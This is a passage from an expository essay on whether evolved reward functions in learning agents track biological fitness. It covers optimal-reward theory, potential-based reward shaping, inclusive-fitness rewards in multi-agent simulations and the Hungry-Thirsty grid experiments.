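# Do Evolved Reward Functions Track Fitness? Fitness as the Default Reward of Learning Agents, and When Evolution Adds Biases

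## Reward, fitness, and why the one is taken to equal the other by default

Animals and many computer programs learn by trial and error, gradually repeating actions that led to good results and dropping those that did not. Reinforcement learning is the formal theory of this kind of learning. In the theory, an agent has an internal rule, called the reward function, that turns events into numbers, and it learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total over time. The theory assumes the reward function is given. An engineer writes it for a machine, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) traces an animal's reward function to evolution.

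Natural selection acts on a different quantity, fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. Many biologists who model the evolution of learning assume that evolution produces learners whose reward is their fitness. This is the simplest assumption, and a short proof supports it. If one of the proof's premises fails, however, selection may favour a learner that finds something else rewarding, such as a drink of water or revenge on a thief.

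### One life, three quantities

Take a single agent that eats, drinks and breeds. Over its life it has 2,000 meals, 3,000 drinks and four young.

Selection acts on the number of offspring, here four. Strictly, fitness is the expected number, averaged over all the luck such an individual might have had. Borgstede's *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* weights each offspring by its own prospects of reproducing. Theorists of inclusive fitness also count the offspring of relatives, and *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses that sum directly as a reward for artificial agents. In a simulation, the researcher picks a score, often the amount of food eaten, and selects agents by it.

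The agent's learning increases its lifetime reward, which is not the same as its fitness. Suppose its reward function gives 1 for a meal, 0.5 for a drink and 0 for a birth. Then its lifetime reward is 3,500, and learning increases that total without taking its offspring into account.

The third quantity is value, the agent's learned estimate of the reward that lies ahead from its current state. From the top of a hill, the agent sees the willows that mark the stream. It has not drunk yet, so it has had no reward, but it has learned from earlier trips to expect one. The whole set of such estimates is its value function, and from moment to moment the agent moves towards states with higher estimates.

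Value, reward and fitness can easily differ. If the stream has dried up, the agent has walked towards high value but gets no reward. If the water is foul but tastes fine, the agent gets its reward but loses fitness. When its young are born, this agent gains fitness but gets no reward, because its reward rule gives no reward for births.

### What evolution sets and what experience sets

Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which work from birth without learning, from secondary rewards, which an animal learns to find rewarding because they predict a primary one. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, illustrate this with sugar. Glucose is a primary reward for many animals. A particular fruit is not rewarding at first, but an animal that keeps getting glucose from it comes to respond to the fruit itself. For example, if glucose has a reward value of 1 and nine out of ten of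 these fruits are ripe, the learned value of the fruit settles near 0.9. If the trees stop bearing ripe fruit, that value falls towards zero.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) hypothesizes that the primary reward function, which evolution sets, captures what stays the same across environments, including the constant features of the agent's own body and learning machinery. The value function, which the agent learns from experience, captures what is peculiar to its own environment. For example, sugar feeds an animal in every valley and every generation, so an inherited response to it is useful everywhere. Which fruit carries the sugar depends on the valley, so a liking for a particular fruit is better learned than inherited.

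A secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless the primary reward still follows it at least occasionally, so one way to tell the two apart is to stop the pairing. By this test, curiosity looks primary. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews experiments in which the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no other primary reward follows. It also notes that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to anything. So the primary rewards of real animals already include some that are only distantly connected to producing offspring. This suggests that evolution has not built a rule that rewards only births, though it doesn't refute the default, because exploring may well be good for fitness.

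In psychology, "reward" usually means an object, such as a piece of food, but in reinforcement learning it means a signal. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that this signal always arises in the animal's own neural circuits, even when a tasty object outside sets it off. Things in the world, such as water, sugar and rivals, have no reward value until a nervous system assigns it. Evolution could have assigned these values differently, so whether they track fitness is a real question.

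### The best reward function for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the question of which assignment evolution should favour into an optimisation problem. It has these ingredients:

- an agent A, with its senses, memory and learning rule all fixed, and only the reward function left open;
- a space R of reward functions that this agent could carry;
- a distribution P over the environments in which such agents may find themselves;
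- a history h, the full record of one agent's observations and actions over its life;
- a fitness function F, which gives each history a number F(h).

Draw an environment e from P, put the agent in it with some reward function r, and let it live and learn. The result is a history, partly random, and the history has a fitness. The optimal reward function is the member of R with the highest expected fitness:

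r∗ = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with e drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here ⟨A(r), e⟩ stands for the process in which agent A, learning from r, interacts with e.

This formula contains one search inside another. Evolution searches over r across generations, while each agent searches over ways of behaving within its lifetime, guided by the r it was born with. In engineering, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines the best reward with the same formula, but people take the place of evolution and F is whatever measure of performance the user cares about.

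The "arg max" assumes that evolution finds the best reward function. Mutation and selection are not guaranteed to do so in a large space, but Singh and colleagues say that their arguments do not depend on it. The arguments require only that some reward functions confer an advantage over others.

The most important member of R here is the fitness-based reward function, f. It rewards the agent only for changes in fitness, so the rewards over a whole life add up to F(h). If fitness is the number of children, f can give a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Singh and colleagues require R to contain f, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than f, but this leaves open whether it can do better.

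### The argument for the default

If an agent always finds the behaviour that maximises its expected total reward, whatever the reward function, then no reward function can give it higher expected fitness than fitness itself.

Call a complete rule for behaving, one that fixes what the agent does after any course of events, a policy, and write it π. Let W(π, e) be the expected fitness of an agent that follows π in environment e, and let G(π, e; r) be the total reward it can expect if its reward function is r. By the definition of f, total fitness-based reward is fitness, and so

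G(π, e; f) = W(π, e) for every π and every e.

An agent with reward f picks the policy that maximises the left side. This policy also maximises the right side, so the agent's expected fitness is the largest W(π, e) that any policy achieves in e. With a different reward function r, the same agent picks the policy that maximises G(π, e; r). That policy comes from the same set of policies, so its expected fitness is at most that largest W(π, e). The agent with r therefore has no higher expected fitness than the agent with f in any environment, and so no higher on average over P.

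The proof assumes that the agent knows which environment it is in. If the agent has to find out, the proof changes slightly. The agent now chooses a single policy for its whole life, including exploration, to maximise the average of W(π, e) over P. The same argument holds, provided that the agent's expectations about the world match P.

For any agent, r∗ does at least as well as f. No reward function does better than f for a perfect maximiser, so in that case r∗ and f do equally well. Any advantage of another reward over f must therefore come from some way in which the agent or its situation falls short of the ideal.

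Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar view by studying human preferences. They argue that if an agent fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world, a utility function for the expected number of descendants does *strictly* better than one that puts weight on intermediate actions such as eating and having sex. The proof above shows only that it does no worse. To show that it does strictly better, we must also assume that the weight on eating sometimes makes the agent eat a meal it should have passed up.

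Another, perhaps more persuasive, reason to start from f is that it is the best reward in every environment for a perfect maximiser. A reward for descendants therefore never needs retuning, whereas a reward for sweetness has to change if sweet things stop being nourishing.

### Fitness is enough, but other rewards do as well

The proof shows that f is sufficient, but many other reward functions lead a perfect maximiser to the same behaviour.

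Rescaling is the simplest case. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the best policy stays best. As Barto, Singh and Lewis note, one can also add a constant to the reward at every time step. This is harmless if all lives have the same length, as they do in many simulations. But if the agent's behaviour affects how long it lives, the constant rewards it for staying alive. For example, if the reward is 2 per child plus 0.1 per time step, a life of 100 steps with three children gives a total of 6 + 10 = 16, and a life of 150 steps with one child gives 2 + 15 = 17, so the maximiser chooses the longer life with fewer children.

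A much larger family comes from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. They were looking for ways to speed up learning with extra rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping, without leading the learner astray. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state of the agent and its world. When the agent takes action a and passes from state s to state s′, pay it

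r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent marks down reward for each step of delay. The agent thus receives the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a life these extra terms cancel. Written out for three steps, with later payments discounted,

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

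Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated chip layout, derives the same result for a life of any length. The starting state is the same whatever the agent does, so −Φ(s₀) shifts all totals equally. The final state's potential could still favour some endings over others, which is why *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives one condition for lives of finite length: the potential of every final state must be zero.

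For the agent at the stream, fitness-based reward is 1 per child, with no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose we add the change in a potential that is 2 when the agent has water in its body and 0 when it is thirsty or dead. If it drinks, has one child, grows thirsty and dies, its total reward is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, exactly the number of children. If it drinks, grows thirsty, drinks again, grows thirsty and dies, its total is 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0. The reward for drinking guides the agent to water but cannot raise its lifetime total, because it is later subtracted. With a plain bonus of 2 per drink and no subtraction, the first life would total 3 and the second 4, so a perfect maximiser would drink twice and leave no young.

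The theorem also has a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if an added reward is not potential-based, then in some environment, with some original reward, no policy that is best under the new reward is best under the old. This worst-case result suits an engineer who wants a guarantee for tasks not yet known. But selection has acted only in environments that occurred, and there an added reward of the wrong form may do no harm. For example, a reward for eating a certain blue berry makes no difference to an animal whose ancestors never met one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes beyond potentials and characterises all the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged.

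### What it means for a reward to track fitness

Given all this, the claim that evolved rewards track fitness can mean at least three things, and writers do not always specify which.

The strictest reading is equality, in which the total reward over each life equals the fitness of that life. The second requires reward to rank behaviours in the same order as fitness does. The third requires only that the behaviour with the most reward also has the most fitness.

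Suppose an animal can expect three young if it feeds in the valley, two on the slope and one on the ridge. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 equal fitness. Rewards of 30, 20 and 10 don't equal it but preserve the ranking. Rewards of 3, 1 and 2 still rank the valley first but reverse the slope and the ridge. A perfect maximiser goes to the valley under all three sets of rewards. But under the last set, an animal that never discovers the valley will settle on the ridge and have one young, when it could have had two on the slope. So a reward function that agrees with fitness only about the best behaviour tracks fitness poorly for an animal that seldom reaches that behaviour.

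A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still misrank gambles between them. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 put the three places in the right order. But if the animal chooses between valley and ridge by tossing a coin, its expected fitness is 2, the same as on the slope, while its expected reward is 5, compared with 9 on the slope. For the ranking to hold for gambles as well, expected reward must equal expected fitness multiplied by a positive constant, perhaps with another constant added. The transformations in the previous section meet this condition. Shaping with zero potential at the end shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, and so does adding a constant per time step when all lives are equally long.

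A common informal version of the default has a similar problem. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, report that evolutionary models assume that rewards rise with fitness, and they object that the general relation between the two has not been worked out. The objection has some merit, because a reward can rank single events correctly by fitness and still rank whole lives incorrectly. Suppose the reward for each event is the square root of its effect on fitness, so that larger effects bring larger rewards. An event that adds 4 to fitness then gives a reward of 2, while three events that add 1 each give a total reward of 3. The agent prefers the three small events, even though together they add only 3 to fitness.

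### The default at work in biology and behaviour theory

Biologists who model how learning evolves usually take the strong reading. Dridi and Akçay list six such papers, published between 1988 and 2014, in which the reinforcement term in the learning equation is simply the increment in fitness. In a typical equation, the agent holds a value for each action. After it acts, it adds a fraction of the reinforcement it received to that action's value, and in the next round it tends to pick the action with the higher value. The modeller must choose what counts as reinforcement, and the obvious choice is the material payoff, meaning what the animal objectively gained or lost in the interaction. This shortcut seems reasonable when the modeller is studying something else, such as whether learning from others beats learning alone. But these models cannot serve as evidence for the default, because they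 assume it.

Behaviour theory reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Psychologists of learning say that an event reinforces a behaviour if the behaviour becomes more frequent when the event follows it. This definition risks becoming circular when it is used to explain behaviour outside the laboratory. For example, a pigeon pecks because grain is a reinforcer, and grain is a reinforcer because the pigeon pecks for it. Borgstede tries to avoid this circularity by defining a reinforcer's value in terms of births and survival.

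Borgstede starts from William Baum's idea of a phylogenetically important event, one that directly affects survival or reproduction, such as finding food or meeting a predator. Spending more time on a behaviour changes how often such events occur, and each event changes the animal's chances of surviving and its expected number of offspring. Borgstede treats survival as a form of reproduction in which the animal produces one individual, itself, slightly older. He weights both survival and offspring by reproductive value, which measures how much an individual of that kind contributes to the future population. The reinforcer value of an extra unit of time is the change in how often each event occurs, multiplied by the event's weighted effect on survival and offspring, and summed over all events.

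In an invented example, an extra hour of foraging brings 0.2 more food finds a day. Each find raises the probability of surviving to the next season by 0.05 and expected offspring by 0.01. A surviving adult has a reproductive value of 2 and a newborn has a value of 1. One find is then worth 0.05 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11, and the extra hour is worth 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022.

That product is also the amount by which the extra hour raises fitness. Borgstede's main result is therefore that the reinforcer value of additional time at a behaviour equals its marginal effect on fitness. Total reinforcer value and fitness change by the same amount at every point, so they can differ only by a constant, and the animal in his model tracks fitness in this strong sense. The model also yields testable predictions. An event that improves fertility should reinforce more strongly in an animal in good condition, whose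 offspring will have better prospects, and an event that improves survival should reinforce more strongly in an animal in poor condition.

However, the result is weaker support for the default than it first appears. Borgstede assumes from the outset that animals, in situations like those in which their species evolved, behave as if they maximised reinforcer value and fitness at the same time. The conclusion that the two coincide follows almost directly from that assumption. He says openly that he takes no position on whether animals really maximise anything, or on whether reinforcer value corresponds to anything in the brain. He shows exactly what a reinforcer's value would have to be if the default were true. He also fairly criticises Singh and colleagues for using food eaten as their measure of fitness, since the effect of food on fitness varies with the environment and the individual's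 state.

### Where the proof can fail

The proof needs an agent that finds the best policy, which takes time and foresight. Singh and colleagues grant that a plain fitness-based reward would lead an agent to fitness-maximising behaviour if the agent could learn for long enough in a stable world, with a learning method and a representation of the world that ensure convergence. But lives are short, and fitness accrues throughout life, including the early period before the agent has learned much. A reward that speeds learning can therefore yield more fitness than one that is correct in the long run. In one of their simulations, a hungry and thirsty agent does better when its reward penalises thirst, although only eating counts towards its fitness.

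Potential-based shaping can help such an agent for a while without changing which policy is best under f. Singh and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora that adding a shaping reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. Experience gradually overwrites those estimates. An agent that will never reach the best policy anyway gains little from a guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and it may instead need a reward that permanently changes its behaviour.

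An agent that learns successfully can still lack the foresight to maximise fitness if it discounts future rewards. A child born late adds as much to fitness as a child born early (at least in a population of constant size), but a discounting agent values the later child less. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Singh and colleagues use in their simulations, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per child would therefore prefer one child now to two children 100 steps later, even though its reward function matches fitness exactly.

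The second premise is that the agent can sense what f rewards. R has to contain f, and an animal can carry f only if some signal in its body registers changes in fitness when they happen. Often there is no such signal. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and no learning rule can use a reward that arrives after death. A meal or a narrow escape also changes an animal's expected number of offspring by a small amount that no sense organ detects. Singh and colleagues observe that even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly conclude that when an agent lacks a perfect prior understanding of the world, it is evolutionarily advantageous for the agent to get utility from such intermediate actions.

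The last premise is that changing an agent's reward function leaves its environment the same. It is easy to miss because it appears only in the notation, where the proof compares an agent with f and an agent with r in the same environment e. The premise fails when the environment contains other agents who can tell what this one wants, because changing its reward function then changes how they behave. An agent that enjoys fighting over food will sometimes fight when the food isn't worth it. If its neighbours know this and leave its food alone, it can end up with more than an agent that fights only when the food is worth the fight. The inequality in the proof doesn't rule this out, because the second agent's neighbours have no such reason to leave its food alone, so the two agents are not in the same environment.

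How much this matters depends on whether players can observe one another's utility functions. Dridi and Akçay summarise the main result of models in which preferences themselves evolve. If players can observe these functions before they act, preferences that give weight to another's outcome may be evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace them once nearly everyone has them. If players cannot observe them, selection leads to a utility function that corresponds exactly to fitness. Animals do not display their utility functions, but those that meet repeatedly reveal a good deal about them by how they respond to each other.

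## Agents rewarded directly with their genetic success

The programmer of a simulated world can count the living copies of each agent's genes, which no animal can do for itself. The programmer can therefore put the default into practice by giving each agent this count as its reward at every step. Two groups of researchers have proposed rewards of this kind, and they first had to choose among several definitions of fitness.

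### Counting copies of genes

A simulation that imitates nature takes a lot of computation because it has to run each agent's learning inside evolution's slower search for a reward function. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) proposed dropping the evolutionary search. They argue that if the programmer supplies a reward that already measures genetic success, learning alone can find behaviour that is increasingly good at surviving and breeding.

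Each agent carries a genome, a list of integers. The kinship k(i, j) of two agents is the share of positions at which their genomes match, so two agents with 32 genes that match at 8 positions have a kinship of 0.25. While agent i is alive, its reward at step t is K(t), the sum of its kinship with every agent alive at that step, itself included. A lone agent gets 1 per step, and an agent with two identical copies and one half-matching relative gets 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5.

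At death the agent gets a final reward, the discounted sum of K over all the steps that follow. Its total reward, seen from the start, is then

K(1) + γK(2) + γ²K(3) + …

and this series runs on past the agent's death without a break. An agent therefore loses nothing by dying except its own place in the count. Without the final reward, an agent with 20 living copies besides itself would lose 21 points for every step by which it died early, and it would learn to cling to life even when its death would help its family.

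Abrantes and colleagues call a reward aligned if maximising it also maximises fitness. They claim that their reward is always aligned, though it may not be the best one for a given learner. The claim of alignment is nearly true by definition if fitness means the discounted number of gene copies. But discounting can give the distant future very little weight. In their example, with γ = 0.9 and room for at most 100 agents, everything that happens more than 88 steps after an agent's death adds less than 0.1 to its final reward. Their agents live for at most about 50 steps, so at that discount a family that flourished for two lifetimes and then starved would score almost as well as one that lasted forever.

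They tested the reward on a 50 by 50 grid with five founders, each with a different genome of a single gene. An agent must eat one unit of food per step, and it bears an identical offspring once it is old enough, has stored enough food and has an empty tile nearby. It can also attack its neighbours, and a killer gets half of its victim's stored food. There are no mutations, and the gene only labels an agent's family and does not affect behaviour. Each family has its own neural network, which learns what to do and takes the kinship of nearby agents as one of its inputs.

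The families went through four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to breed, and violence within families peaked as relatives met more often. In the third stage they began to spare their kin, and the average lifespan was longest. In the last stage, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them. This can raise their reward because agents stop being fertile at 40 and die soon after 50. An old agent gives up about ten steps in the count, while its food may allow a young copy to have a child that lives for fifty. When Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family ended up smaller. Blocking them at an earlier stage made the family larger.

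They also compared their learners with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that varies a network's weights at random and shifts towards those that score well, without using the details of what happened in each life. The learners had larger populations, longer lives and more births. When the best families from both methods shared one world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. This is decent evidence that learning can replace evolution's search over behaviour, although, as they acknowledge, CMA-ES was not made for worlds in which the other agents keep changing. The comparison doesn't test whether fitness is the best reward. Testing that would require learners rewarded with gene copies to compete with learners rewarded for something else, as happens when a population's rewards evolve.

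### Hamilton's rule as a reward

An agent that lets its niece eat it has clearly stopped maximising its personal payoff. Whether it has also stopped maximising fitness depends on whose offspring count. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that an individual's inclusive fitness should take in its effects on the offspring of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness r. His rule for when selection favours a helpful act is

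rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the act costs the helper and b is the number it adds for the recipient.

Suppose an act lowers the helper's own payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If the recipient is a full sibling, relatedness (r) is 1/2 and the act changes the helper's inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5. For a half-sibling, r is 1/4 and the change is −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25. For a stranger, r is 0 and the change is −1. An agent that finds it rewarding to help a full sister and unrewarding to help a stranger therefore has rewards that match inclusive fitness, even though its personal payoff falls by 1 in both cases, so affection for close kin is not by itself a bias in the sense that matters here.

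*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (October 2025) turns this rule into a reward for learning agents that play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player can help the other, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's, where h is the share of their genes that match, so helping changes the reward by −c + hb.

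In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible genome of six two-valued genes, all played against one another. They could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. With ordinary rewards, they always defected. In the second experiment, the agents lived in eight communities of eight identical agents. They could not tell opponents apart, so each played the same way against all of them. Cooperation was more common when most of an agent's links stayed within its own community and when b was large compared with c. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé had already presented both experiments at a workshop in 2022, in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

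The agents in the first experiment follow Hamilton's rule because of how they are rewarded. The reward for helping is −c + hb, so any competent learner will help exactly when hb > c. No agents are born or die in these experiments, so the results show that the agents learned to maximise their reward, but don't test whether selection would favour that reward.

The values of h and r also differ. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give an individual a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0 to a randomly chosen member of the population. But the 64 genomes match at three of six positions on average, so a typical stranger has h = 0.5. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the reward for helping that stranger is +0.5, the same as for the full sibling above, while Hamilton's rule gives −1. Selection would not favour this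 help, because the stranger's offspring are no more likely to carry the helper's genes than the population is on average.

### Three ways to score a family

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma stand in for fitness, but in a world with births and deaths the designer has to define it. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes three rewards that define fitness differently. The table compares them using a family of four identical agents with no other relatives, which has two possible futures. In one, the family stays at four for 100 steps. In the other, it jumps to ten for 50 steps, and then a famine leaves two for the next 50. The last two columns give each reward's undiscounted total over the 100 steps.

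| Reward | What the agent receives at each step | Steady family | Boom and famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Its similarity to each distinct genome still alive, counted once however many copies there are | 100 | 100 |
| Replication | The change since the last step in the number of living agents, weighted by similarity | 0 | −2 |
| Combined | The number of living agents, weighted by similarity | 400 | 600 |

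An agent with the longevity reward is indifferent between the two futures, an agent with the replication reward prefers the steady family, and an agent with the combined reward prefers the boom. All three rewards are reasonable readings of "genetic success". The replication reward is closest to the biologist's count of offspring. Its total depends only on the family's initial and final size, because the terms in between cancel, as they did with potential-based shaping.

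The paper proposes these rewards for Neural MMO, a simulated landscape in which agents forage and fight, but does not test them there. It says the combined reward corresponds to the one Abrantes and colleagues had used in their grid. It also says the 2020 results do not yet clearly show social arrangements that go beyond teams. One such arrangement, so far only hypothesized, is that type A might learn to mediate between two enemies, B and C, if it shares 60% of its genes with each of them and they share only 20% with each other.

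### Relatives the agent cannot affect

The rewards above include the help that an individual receives from its relatives, which Hamilton's definition excludes. An agent's own payoff includes whatever its partner gave it, and the count of living kin includes relatives the agent has never met. Levin and Grafen call this kind of total a simple-weighted sum and stress that it isn't inclusive fitness, because it counts some effects twice.

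In biology, counting the same help twice can reverse the predicted direction of selection. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, consider a gene for helping full siblings. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the sibling's by 1.5. The correct score is ½ × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so selection acts against the gene. But a carrier's siblings often carry the gene too, and on average they give the carrier 0.75 in return. Adding this help to the carrier's score gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = +0.5, which wrongly implies that the gene spreads. The error is that the same 0.75 is counted for both the sibling who gives the help and the one who receives it.

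A learner mostly avoids this error because it compares its own actions. If its sibling will help it anyway, the learner receives the 0.75 whether or not it helps, and the difference between the two actions is still −0.25. Wild and West describe the same cancellation in their dispute with Lutz Fromhage and colleagues, who favour a measure that includes the help an individual receives. When that measure is used to compare an actor that helps with the same actor not helping, the difference is again the change in inclusive fitness. The cancellation is only reliable when effects add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches, it isn't clear how much of the surplus each of them caused, and Levin and Grafen cite several models in which the simple-weighted sum then wrongly predicts which gene will spread.

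Even when the extra terms cancel, they make learning slower. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that, for learners that follow an estimated gradient, subtracting a term that does not depend on the agent's action leaves the expected direction of improvement unchanged and can reduce the noise. Suppose that feeding a nephew raises the count by 1, while the count for the rest of the family fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5 for unrelated reasons. To estimate the effect of feeding to within a standard error of 0.5, the agent has to try feeding and not feeding about 200 times each. If the standard deviation were 1, eight times each would be enough. Feeding is the better action in both cases, but an animal that lives for fifty steps only has time to learn this in the second.

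Engineers meet the same problem when a team of software agents shares one reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a common remedy, in which each agent's reward is the shared reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken some default action. The difference measures the agent's own contribution, and any action that increases it also increases the shared reward. Hamilton's definition removes the influence of others for a similar reason, though his aim was to predict selection rather than to speed up learning.

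### When a whole lineage shares a risk

So far, fitness has meant the expected number of offspring or gene copies. This average can be misleading when all members of a lineage share the same good or bad luck.

Suppose one lineage breeds in a river valley, where good generations and floods are equally likely. It triples in a good generation and halves in a flood, so on average it multiplies by (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 per generation. A second lineage lives on the hillside and multiplies by 1.3 every generation. The valley is much better by expected offspring.

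But growth compounds, so one good generation and one flood together multiply the valley lineage by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is √1.5, or about 1.22, per generation. After 20 generations with ten floods, the valley lineage has grown 58-fold and the hillside lineage 190-fold. The valley's average over all possible histories is still far higher, at about 73,000-fold, because a few very lucky histories produce enormous numbers. The hillside lineage is nevertheless ahead in about 59% of histories after 20 generations and about 76% after 100, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

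This happens only if the floods are shared. If each member of a large lineage met good or bad luck independently, about half would triple and half would halve in every generation, so the lineage would grow steadily by a factor of 1.75 and expected offspring would be the right measure. When the risk is shared, the right measure is long-run growth, calculated as the average logarithm of the growth factor, which is about 0.20 for the valley and 0.26 for the hillside. An animal that prefers the hillside may look timid to an observer who uses expected young as the baseline, but that baseline is wrong here, and the animal has no bias against fitness.

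Abrantes and colleagues suggest a reward of this type for future work but have not tested it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of current to previous gene copies, and they call it the Kelly reward, after a rule for investors who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets. The reward they did test adds up expected copies, so in a world with floods it would favour the valley, at least for agents that plan far enough ahead.

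### Rare and late signals

A practical objection to all these rewards is that births and deaths are rare and often come long after the behaviour that caused them. A family that forages badly eats its reserves at first, and by the time a member starves, the agents have taken many other actions that could have caused the death.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* acknowledges the difficulty for its planned experiments, where an agent's action may affect events far away and much later. Its solution so far is to use stronger learning methods, including networks with memory. Its completed experiments avoid the problem because every game gives rewards immediately and the agents ignore future rewards.

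Abrantes and colleagues calculated an agent's final reward from the value estimates of its surviving relatives, weighted by kinship, so they didn't have to keep running the simulation after each death. If close kin are likely to do well, so are the dead agent's genes. If no kin survive, the final reward is zero. To speed up learning during life, in some runs they replaced the count of living kin with the food that all kin collected at that step, again weighted by kinship. This "sugary reward" gives an agent immediate feedback on its foraging.

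They consider the sugary reward almost equivalent to the original in such simple worlds, though less correct. The families progressed smoothly through the four stages in runs with the sugary reward. With the original reward, the same stages appeared, but the families took longer to learn and some fell far behind others for a time. So even in a project built to reward agents with fitness itself, agents learned faster with a reward for food. Food was a safe substitute because, in that world, an agent of fertile age with enough stored food and a free tile beside it always gives birth.

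## A hungry and thirsty agent that does better when it is not rewarded for fitness alone

In the grid of Abrantes and colleagues, agents learned faster when they were rewarded for food instead of living kin. The designers chose that substitute by hand, but Singh and colleagues had searched for substitutes more systematically in 2009. They fixed one learner and one kind of world, measured fitness as food eaten, and tried thousands of reward functions to find which led the learner to eat the most over its life.

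### Food in one corner, water in another

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a grid of 6 by 6 cells, with walls that split it into four rooms and gaps that let the agent through. One corner always has food and another always has water. The program picks these corners at random for each agent, and they stay fixed for its life of 75,000 steps.

At each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. After a meal, the agent is not hungry for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking ends the agent's thirst but adds nothing to its fitness. Thirst then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

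The agent senses its position, hunger and thirst. Its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function is four numbers, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tested each set with several settings of the learning algorithm and kept its best result, so that no reward function scored poorly merely because the settings didn't suit it.

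### How the agent learns

The agents use Q-learning, a standard method. Each agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, and occasionally a random one. After each step it updates the entry for what it just did:

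Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments. The square bracket contains a new estimate, which combines the reward with the best entry in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1, all entries are zero, and the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it eats. The entry for eating rises to 0.1, but the entry for the move that brought the agent to the food is still zero. The next time the agent makes that move, that move's entry rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01, and the entry for the move before it is still zero. So the effect of the reward spreads back through the table one step at a time, and is small at first.

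Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), who reused the grid in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, count between 5 and 16 steps from the food to the water, depending on which corners the two are in. In the worst case, an agent that gets thirsty at the food has to walk 16 steps, drink, and walk 16 steps back before it can eat again. It must then use its table to connect a meal to a decision it made more than 30 steps earlier.

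### Why the simplest fitness reward did so badly

The simplest fitness-based reward is positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. Agents with this reward did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that these agents explored too little, and a calculation using the update rule shows how this could happen.

The table starts with random entries between −0.001 and 0.001. Suppose the highest entry in some cell, 0.001, is for walking into a wall. The agent walks into the wall, stays where it is and gets zero reward. With α at 0.1, the entry shrinks to 0.000999, which may well still be the highest, in which case the agent walks into the wall again. It would take about 700 attempts to halve the entry. Only an occasional random action gets the agent away sooner.

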